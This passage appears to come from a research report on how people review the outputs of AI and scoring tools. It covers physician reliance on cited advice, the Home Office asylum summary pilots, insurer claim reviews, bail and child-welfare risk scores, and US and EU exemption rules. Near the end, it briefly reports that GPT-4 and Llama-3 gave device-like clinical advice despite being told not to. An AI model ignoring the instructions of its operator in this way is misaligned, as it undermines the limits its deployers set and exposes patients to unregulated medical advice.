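In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what doctors do with the sources behind an answer. They built CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected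 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. When the physicians and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, the physicians rejected wrong advice 65% of the time and right advice 36% of the time, so they were 1.8 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. By the formula in *Beyond AI advice*, that ratio would have had to be about 3.6 for their overrides to improve on following CORA every time.

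The citations made a large difference. When CORA was wrong and a physician had the right answer, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and a physician who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it in a citation.

The result still matters for the US exclusion of clinical decision support, because these doctors reviewed the basis of the recommendation. When the basis looked sound but the recommendation was wrong, they usually abandoned a correct answer.

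Specialists sometimes defer to AI less readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they dropped a correct judgement because of wrong advice. The share of wrong advice that they accepted was higher, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

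### Which remedies work

The dermatologists and pathologists had both decided before they saw the output, which is a popular remedy, but they still abandoned some correct answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people also guessed first and then moved towards the language model's answer, though less strongly when it was wrong. Participants who read arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

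Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people accepted an AI's recommendation more often when it came with an explanation, whether the recommendation was right or wrong (cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). Newer models can write much more fluent explanations, and *To Believe or Not To Believe* found that such explanations raised people's trust in the AI and made them worse at spotting its errors. Showing people retrieved passages instead of explanations made them rely on the AI less.

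A more promising approach is to withhold the AI's judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims that the AI was unsure about. Some saw the AI's judgement and others saw only the evidence it had found. People who saw only the evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden judgement was correct, up from 71.3% without help. When its judgement was wrong, they were right 64% of the time, about the same as without help. Every other form of assistance in the study either failed to help or also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

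This supports the distinction in European law between supplying information and recommending an action, although that distinction disappears in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. A search program without the prosecutor's motive seems to leave readers more room to disagree.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but produced no significant gain on the others. This result gives little support to the FDA's old rule that software should list several options.

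Showing people how uncertain a model is can help them choose which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw how uncertain the model was about particular relations in its answer searched the web about twice as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right. People without this information searched about equally often in both cases.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested one kind of remedy, prompts that make users stop and think while they review an AI-written plan and draft. People who had to consider the plan's assumptions were less likely than people who saw no prompt to judge correctly whether it contained errors.

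Training has helped in the Pakistani courts, where it closely matched the tool and the work. The evidence from hiring is weaker. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious bias before they screened CVs. Choices that went against common stereotypes then rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

### What the laboratory leaves out

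Participants in these experiments seldom had anything to lose. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, and no applicant lost a job because of their mistakes. Doctors at work can be sued, so they may check the AI's output more carefully than the dermatologists in the experiments did. Recruiters at work may check it less carefully than Dell'Acqua's, who received feedback during practice.

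Law students had more than twice as long per case as court staff, which probably helped the unaided group most. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that trials with clinicians have mostly used written cases. Those trials therefore don't test doctors reading a screen while a patient talks.

An hour-long experiment cannot show what happens after six months, but Dell'Acqua's data hint that people's effort declines with use. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent 12 seconds longer per application than unaided recruiters in the first half of the scored task, and 8 seconds longer in the second half. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that repeated success made checking seem less worthwhile. One became more careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

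A tool that is nearly always right is the hardest kind to reproduce in an experiment. Dratsch's radiologists saw 12 errors in 40 cases. Each of Dell'Acqua's groups made about 1,300 scored decisions. If the tool were right 99% of the time, only about 13 of those decisions would involve an error, too few to measure how often people catch them. Researchers can plant more errors, but participants who receive feedback will then learn that the tool is less reliable than the one the experiment is meant to represent.

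## Evidence from tools in use

Researchers who study tools in use often have only the override rate, because nobody deliberately inserts wrong answers into a tool's output at work. A low rate can mean that staff have stopped checking or that the tool is nearly always right. To tell which, researchers need the output to change while the cases stay the same, or somebody who knows independently that the output was wrong.

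### Separating deference from agreement

Many scoring tools convert a number into a label such as low, medium or high risk. People just above and just below a cut-off are almost identical, so if those above it fare much worse, the label probably caused the difference. In 2018, Bo Cowgill used this method to study bail decisions in Broward County, Florida, where judges saw a risk score called COMPAS. Defendants just above a cut-off spent one to four weeks longer in jail before trial than defendants just below it. The method works well for scores but can't be applied to summaries, which have no cut-off.

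Employers often introduce a tool in stages, so researchers can also estimate its effect by comparing offices that have it with offices still waiting. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced a language-model assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most.

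The same researchers found that when the assistant was down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before its introduction, so they had apparently learned from it. An interruption can also expose dependence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in four Polish clinics who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

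The most direct method is to collect a tool's real errors and count how many the staff corrected. This is seldom possible because finding the errors requires knowing the right answers, and an organisation that already knew them would have little need for the tool.

### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has introduced two language-model tools into its asylum casework. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript of a claimant's interview into a short document for the caseworker. The interview is often the main evidence in a claim, and its transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the claimant's country.

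Both tools do preparatory work in the ordinary sense, and the first closely resembles the "neutral summaries" that the European Commission would exempt from the AI Act. The Home Office tested them in a few decision-making units between May and December 2024, with some staff using the tool and others working as before. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports the results.

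| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Replies to the staff survey | 26 | 39 |
| Would go on using the tool | 65% | 54% |
| Doubts about accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

The 23-minute saving is 32%, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. About 12 of the 37 minutes were saved before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Staff logged these times themselves, and the department chose the units because they were available, so the figures are only a rough guide to what other offices would save.

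The share of users who were not fully confident in the summaries, which critics often quote, seems to represent six people out of 26. The survey after the second phase drew only six replies, and the department left them out.

The 9% figure is more informative. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had information missing. Because caseworkers saw only the screened summaries, the pilot could not show whether they would have noticed the bad ones. The department could have tested this by giving the removed summaries to volunteers working on closed cases.

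### Did the summaries change any decisions?

The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions. Assessors had scored a sample of decisions using Calibre, the department's quality-assurance system, and upheld a similar proportion with and without the tool. The published evaluation gives neither the proportions nor the size of the sample. If the assessors had scored every logged case in the summary pilot and upheld about half, a difference of up to 11 percentage points between the groups could still have been due to chance.

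Calibre is also not very reliable. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the independent chief inspector of borders (Tuckett, 2026), reports that inspectors counted 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 as satisfactory while the department counted 62%, and that the two figures could not be reconciled. Senior caseworkers also re-examine the work of the technical specialists who do the scoring, and in the year to March 2025, which includes the pilots, they rated only 28% of the sampled assessments of decisions as satisfactory.

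The department also compared outcomes. It found no significant difference for the most common nationality in the summary pilot, and similar outcomes across nationalities in the search pilot. This is mildly reassuring, but errors can cancel out. If one summary omits a threat and another omits a contradiction, one claimant may wrongly be refused protection and another wrongly granted it, without changing the overall grant rate.

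Evaluators interviewed 11 users of the summaries to look for over-reliance. None thought that a summary had influenced their decision or could have, because the summaries did not replace any stage of the process. But people are poor judges of whether a tool has influenced them. In the CV-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, even participants who rated the tool's recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them.

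The evaluation therefore measured time fairly directly but hardly measured influence. Randomly withholding the summary in some cases and following those cases through to appeal would have been a much better test. The appeal data would have been a problem, though. Tuckett found that since moving to a new case-management system, the department had been unable to tell its units how appeals against their decisions had turned out.

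### The rule that caseworkers read everything

Ministers answer most criticism by pointing to the caseworker's role. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the minister then responsible, states that caseworkers are "required to read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant". If they do, a bad summary should do limited harm, because whatever it leaves out is still in the transcript.

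The reported time saving is a problem because it comes from spending less time reviewing transcripts. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, goes slightly too far in arguing that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. A reader who knows the outline of a story gets through the full version faster, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher.

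The effect of a summary also depends on who reads it. In Tuckett's staff survey, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often worked under a model in which the interviewer also decides the claim. Those caseworkers have heard the testimony, so a summary mostly saves them from rereading it. A colleague who takes over the file has not heard it, and would never see parts of the evidence if they skipped the transcript. The average of 23 minutes does not distinguish between these two situations.

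Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the AI's output against the source. This is compatible with the minister's answer, since a person can read a transcript without comparing it with a summary. But it leaves the checking up to individual caseworkers, and checking takes time. Of the caseworkers who answered Tuckett's survey, 84% thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of caseworkers' work over its quality. Many were also new; those who leave typically do so after about 11 months.

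The legal argument against the tools applies even if they do not make the decisions. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned from barristers by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, starts from the long-standing duty to take everything material into account in an asylum claim. The Electronic Immigration Network, an information service for immigration lawyers, reports the opinion's view that relying on summaries creates "a significant risk" of overlooking something relevant.

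This older duty covers more than the rules on solely automated decisions. A caseworker who reads only the summary and then writes a reasoned refusal has breached the duty, even though the decision is arguably still a human one because the summary recommends no outcome.

The Home Office could settle part of the dispute by checking whether the summaries have replaced reading the transcripts. Its systems presumably record whether a caseworker opened a transcript and for how long, so it could compare those records from before and after the rollout.

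### The tools in live use

The policy-search tool reached all asylum caseworkers by July 2025, and the summaries went live on 27 April 2026. Technical specialists had screened every summary in the pilot, but in live use the department checks only a sample.

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists failed 22% of the 203 summaries they checked for April to July. They checked 56 of the summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. Open Rights Group calls both figures significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

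The tests differ, which complicates the comparison. According to Illingworth, who read the department's disclosures, a summary fails the live test only if the specialist finds it useless for orientation or gives it a low score for factual consistency. The form also asks whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score on that question cannot fail it, whereas the pilot counted missing information as a fault. The live test therefore seems more lenient on omissions, which makes its higher failure rate more worrying.

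Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of summaries, based on about 70,000 cases processed in those four months. The department has not published the number of summaries, so the true share could be higher. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, and they sent seven reports in four months. Even if the tool produced only 5,000 summaries and 15% were faulty, there would have been 750 to report. Staff may have missed the faults, or they may have noticed them and gone back to the transcript without reporting them. The second explanation would be reassuring, but nobody has collected the data to support it.

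The search tool gets less scrutiny still. The department confirmed in August that testing of the tool had ended. Tuckett described its effectiveness and reliability as "varied", and only 38% of the caseworkers surveyed in summer 2025 had used it. In the same survey, 15% reported using other AI tools, and many of them had also used the search tool. Inspectors found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews, which the department does not allow. The safeguards on an approved preparatory tool do not cover a caseworker who pastes a claim into a different one.

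The Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing an official country note of July 2021, and a first judge relied on the same reference. On appeal, the Upper Tribunal could not find the note and concluded on 14 July 2026 that it had apparently never existed (*Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*, 2026). The Upper Tribunal judge suspected that AI had invented it but said this was unproven, and no public evidence ties the case to either asylum tool. The case does show that a caseworker and a judge both accepted a source that neither can have opened.

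Both tools still appear to be in use. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October, called for their suspension and an independent audit, and objected that claimants are still not told about the summaries. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the borders inspector was considering an investigation. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it would publish updated evaluations.

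The productivity case is also in doubt. Open Rights Group calculated that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% below the same period in 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Staff shortages or harder cases could explain these changes, and a staggered introduction would have let the department find out.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

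Researchers and campaigners had worried about passive approval long before language models, and two European scoring systems supplied their favourite figures.

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles using a computerised questionnaire. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third profile were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, obtained figures showing that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The foundation suggested that clerks lacked time, feared having to justify a change to their superiors, or believed the computer was objective.

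Those explanations are plausible, and the rate is suspiciously low for a crude questionnaire. But nobody had independently established which profiles were wrong, and a clerk who disagreed could have steered the answers before the program calculated anything. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the system ended in 2019. The legal issue was that the government had set the criteria by regulation instead of by statute, not how far the clerks deferred to the system.

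Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the program assigns a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the victim receives. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the program's rating in 95% of cases.

This figure is harder to interpret than the Polish one because officers could raise the program's risk rating but not lower it. The 95% agreement would follow from the rules if most of the program's errors overstated the risk, but it would be alarming if the program often understated it.

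The *New York Times* reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, which found that the program had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. A sample made up only of killings cannot show how often officers failed to correct a rating, because it leaves out the cases in which an officer raised the level and the victim came to no harm.

### Insurers' claim reviews in the United States

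The time a reviewer spends can be better evidence than the override rate. At the health insurer Cigna, a program called PxDx compared diagnoses with a list of accepted tests and passed the mismatches to doctors to sign in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had refused payment for more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to open a patient's file.

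Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting program and not AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that the review took place after treatment, so no patient was refused care. This reply is relevant to whether the refusals were justified, but it does not show that a doctor reviewed them. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit by Cigna members to continue.

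The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a place such as a nursing home. The families of two deceased members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans (privately run Medicare plans, mainly for older Americans) sued in 2023. They allege that the insurer used the estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice, and that managers pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length.

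UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and says decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Humana, which faces a similar suit over the same program, has also said that people remain involved in its decisions.

The plaintiffs' most quoted number is that insurers reverse over 90% of the denials that patients appeal. It is weak evidence about denials in general, since very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases. If patients appeal 10 of 1,000 denials and win 9, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9 to 999.

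A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the subcommittee had no comparison group.

The insurer's records might allow a better test. If staff assessed each patient, payment end dates would scatter around the predicted dates, whereas a sharp spike on the predicted day would suggest that the program was setting them. The lawsuit may eventually reveal such records. In 2025 the judge dismissed several state-law claims but let the contract claims proceed, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), so the case now depends on whether the company broke the terms of its own plans.

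On 9 March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*). The plaintiffs won all or part of what they wanted in six of seven categories, according to the trade publication Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

The case was filed three years ago but is still at an early stage. In September the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). No court has yet found that UnitedHealth's staff merely followed the program.

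### Judges and child-welfare staff who depart from scores

American judges have often disagreed with their tools, unlike the staff in the cases above, who supposedly agree too much. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk assessment when setting bail, and made release without a money payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that judges departed from that default more than two-thirds of the time. Releases rose a little at first, but the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits.

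Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later studied risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter ones to low-scoring defendants, though judges appeared to use the tool less over time. Judges were also lenient towards young defendants, despite their high scores, because they considered youth a reason for mercy. The scores did not account for this reason, so even a tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would not have settled the sentence for these judges.

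This counts against the claim that people defer more as they gain experience, but many of these overrides did not improve decisions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) compared judges' decisions to override a bail algorithm with what the algorithm would have done. They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

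In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. A program shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and examined the screeners' decisions.

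The screeners' behaviour changed when the county introduced the program, so they were paying attention to it. They followed the score less often when it was wrong, even where rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. This is the strongest field evidence that a person reviewing a tool's output can catch its errors, because the correct score was known and the errors were not staged.

Unlike a reader of summaries, the screeners took the call themselves and could search the family's records, so they had information about the case that did not come from the program. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that screeners in the same county also reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated was 9 percentage points with the screeners deciding, and would have been about 20 if the county had followed the program's scores automatically.

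The evidence on Cowgill's judges and Allegheny's screeners supports different conclusions about supporting tools, probably in large part because the two groups had different information available. A bail judge often has a few minutes and a thin file, and the score may be the most definite information in it.

### Language models in the field, and what happens after an upgrade

Field studies of language models are newer and mostly measure speed or quality. The main one in courts is still the trial with Pakistani judges. In hiring, the large experiment by Jabarian and Henkel tested AI as an interviewer while recruiters made the hiring decisions. There appears to be much less published evidence from benefits offices, and the Home Office pilots are the nearest equivalent.

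The most useful hospital or clinic study for this purpose is from Nairobi, where Korom and colleagues (2025), a team from the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI, studied 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics. A program built on GPT-4o checked the clinician's notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

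At first, clinicians using the program finished between 35% and 40% of visits with an unresolved red signal, about the same share as colleagues whose signals were hidden. After Penda's managers coached them and began tracking how they responded, the share fell to about 20%, while it stayed at around 40% among those without the program. The model itself had not changed. Its influence on decisions grew because the managers changed how clinicians worked with it, and a classification based on the program's intended purpose would not reflect that.

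None of these studies appears to follow one tool, with the same staff and the same kind of case, through a change of model. The claim that better models turn preparatory outputs into decisive ones has therefore not been tested directly in the field. The studies of risk scores come closest to tracking reliance over several years, and reliance declined in Kentucky and Virginia.

The Home Office may soon create the conditions for such a test. Open Rights Group says both asylum tools are built on GPT-4o, while WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, says GPT-4. The department refers only to a large language model. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027, so the tools may soon need a new model if WIRED is right about which one they use. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) had already warned that supplier updates could change how the tools behave without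 the department noticing.

Another sample of about 200 summaries would probably show whether a new model had halved the failure rate. To learn whether caseworkers had begun to open fewer transcripts, the department would also have to start, before the switch, recording how often transcripts are opened.

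## Audits, surveys and product tests of claimed exemptions

A new model could change how much caseworkers rely on the Home Office's summaries, and this could happen without a review of the tool's legal status. The same is true of most exempt tools, because the organisation that benefits from an exemption usually decides whether its own tool qualifies. New York City has the longest record of how this self-assessment works in practice.

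### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, the employer has published the results, and candidates have received notice. The auditor compares selection rates between groups. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 24/30, or 0.8. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

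Paul Hastings, a law firm, quotes the definition on which these duties depend. The law covers a tool only if it issues a score, classification or recommendation that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, that means one of three things:

- the employer relies on the output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
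- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

The law applies to an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and experience and an interview 30% each. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer applies, even though the software and the recruiters are the same and many of the same people will get the job.

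Each employer decides for itself how this test applies. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls that discretion "unfettered" and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check for compliance as a job seeker would, by searching the websites and job adverts of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

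The other 373 employers may have had no such tool. Some may have had one and decided that it influenced decisions too little for the law to cover it, and others may have broken the law. The researchers could not tell these cases apart from outside, so they could not report a rate of non-compliance. Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

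In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). Proving a breach would normally require the employer's own records of how it weighed the tool's score.

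The department had the most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). But failing to disclose is the main way to break this law, so an inspector who relies on disclosures will miss the worst offenders. Complaints won't reveal them either, because applicants can't complain about a tool they never learn of. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, also describes inconsistent handling of the complaints that did arrive. The department has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

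Self-reporting is a weakness inside government too. A 2026 state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026)). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that number does not show which tools the agencies left out.

### California moves the threshold

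In November 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, proposed rules for technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" it. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) defines "substantially replaces" as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

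Human involvement has a fairly strict meaning here. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The agency said it wanted to focus on higher-risk uses for now and simplify compliance, and that it might revisit the definition.

The California Privacy Protection Agency estimates in its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* that 5,233 firms will have to follow the rules on automated decisions, or 10% of the 52,326 businesses that the whole package affects. LAist reports that agency staff forecast that 90% of the businesses initially required to comply would no longer have to, and that first-year costs would fall from $834 million to $143 million.

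These figures come from the agency's own "knowledge and expertise", not from a survey, so they are only a rough guide. The change of verb accounts for only part of the drop, because the agency also took insurance and criminal justice out of its list of significant decisions and dropped separate rules on profiling workers and students. Still, this exemption grew because a regulator under pressure from business groups, legislators and the governor chose to widen it, not because the software improved.

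Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, fears that companies will escape the rules by claiming human monitoring "in name only". Under the rules' definition, a reviewer who merely approves outputs does not count, but each business judges its own reviewers. If it decides they qualify, it does not have to notify consumers about the technology, so they have nothing to prompt them to challenge its decision. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

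### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered systems that made consequential decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, or were a "substantial factor" in making them. It never took effect. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

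Colorado's new AI law drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Deployers must instead tell people about the technology, explain its role after an adverse decision, and offer correction of wrong data and a human review where commercially reasonable. Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), calls the law "far from a deregulatory measure" because its transparency duties reach more companies and activities.

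Colorado's threshold changed less than its duties. Under the old law, an output could count if it was capable of altering the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires it to "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and actually affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This is harder to prove than the old standard. Unlike California, Colorado does not exempt a tool because a person carefully reviews its output.

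Colorado also takes a position on summaries, while the European Commission's draft takes none on CV summaries. One provision excludes any tool that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or present information for human review. Under another, summarising for human review is not a consequential decision if the system produces no score, ranking or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The first provision does not depend on influence, so a CV summary that leaves out an expired licence would probably be exempt under it, however much the summary affected the recruiter.

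The table shows how the three American laws apply to stages of the job-application tool. Several entries are only probable, because courts have not yet interpreted most of the laws' wording.

| What the recruiter gets | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| A searchable CV database | Outside | Outside if the recruiter decides | Outside |
| A summary, and reads nothing else | Probably outside, as there is no score or recommendation | Possibly covered, as the recruiter reviews no other information | Probably outside |
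| A score, and weighs it against the whole file | Covered if it outweighs every other criterion or overrules them | Outside | Covered if it affects the outcome |
| A shortlist, and never opens the other files | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |

California has the narrowest wording of the three, but it may be the only one to cover the recruiter who reads only summaries, because its test depends on what the person does. The other two tests depend mostly on the kind of output the tool produces.

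### How many systems are exempt in the EU

Nobody knows how many AI systems providers will claim are exempt under the AI Act. The only official estimate is in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to abolish registration for exempt systems. It is a chain of assumptions:

1. About 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees use AI.
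2. A third of them also develop it, which leaves 74,250.
3. A tenth of those have a potentially high-risk system, which leaves 7,425.
4. At most a fifth of these systems qualify for the exemption, which leaves 1,485 companies.

Registering a system would take 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, so abolishing registration would save up to €148,500 a year. Only the 2.5-hour figure comes from a statistical survey. The €148,500 figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and providers outside the EU.

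Independent estimates of the high-risk share are much higher. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, applied the draft law to 106 AI systems used in companies. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. In an earlier survey by appliedAI and partners, about a third of 113 European AI start-ups expected their systems to be high-risk. Neither sample was representative, and both studies predate the final filter.

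The same calculation would give about 740 exempt companies if the high-risk share were 5%, the bottom of the Commission's range, and about 8,600 if it were 58%, which counts all of appliedAI's unclear cases as high-risk. The assumption that a fifth are exempt could also be wrong. The Commission's low figure was a weak argument for abolishing the register, because a small team could read a list of 1,485 companies and the saving was tiny compared with the loss of public information.

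When the Commission consulted a panel of small and medium-sized firms, the most common difficulty, reported by 30%, was uncertainty about the Act's scope and which rules apply. No survey appears to have asked firms which of their systems they regard as exempt under the filter.

The EU register should eventually provide some evidence on claimed exemptions. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement for exempt systems, but providers have little reason to register before the high-risk duties apply in December 2027. After that, researchers will be able to count exemption claims by field and by exemption condition, compare them with the number of registered high-risk systems, and check a provider's stated purpose against its advertising.

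The register will also improve on New York's system, because providers must declare when they claim the exemption. It will not show who uses a system or how much its output affects decisions, and the public will not see information about policing and asylum systems. It will also omit systems that providers believe fall outside the listed uses. If a CV tool is missing, its vendor may consider it unregulated or may have unlawfully failed to register it, so some of New York's ambiguity will remain.

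### Testing products against the legal criteria

A product test can show whether software does what its provider claims in a register. The FDA had not authorised any language model as a decision-support device when Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) ran such a test for *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They asked GPT-4 and Llama-3 for help in simulated clinical scenarios and compared the answers with the American criteria that separate exempt clinical decision support software from medical devices.

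Both models readily gave device-like support even when the researchers told them not to, most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. A vendor therefore cannot assume that its model will follow an instruction never to give device-like advice.

The result alone does not make either model a medical device, but Penn LDI says such tools would probably meet the definition if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. The FDA has also relaxed its policy since the experiment, so some answers that named a single diagnosis or treatment might now fall under its enforcement discretion, though the emergency answers would be the least likely to.

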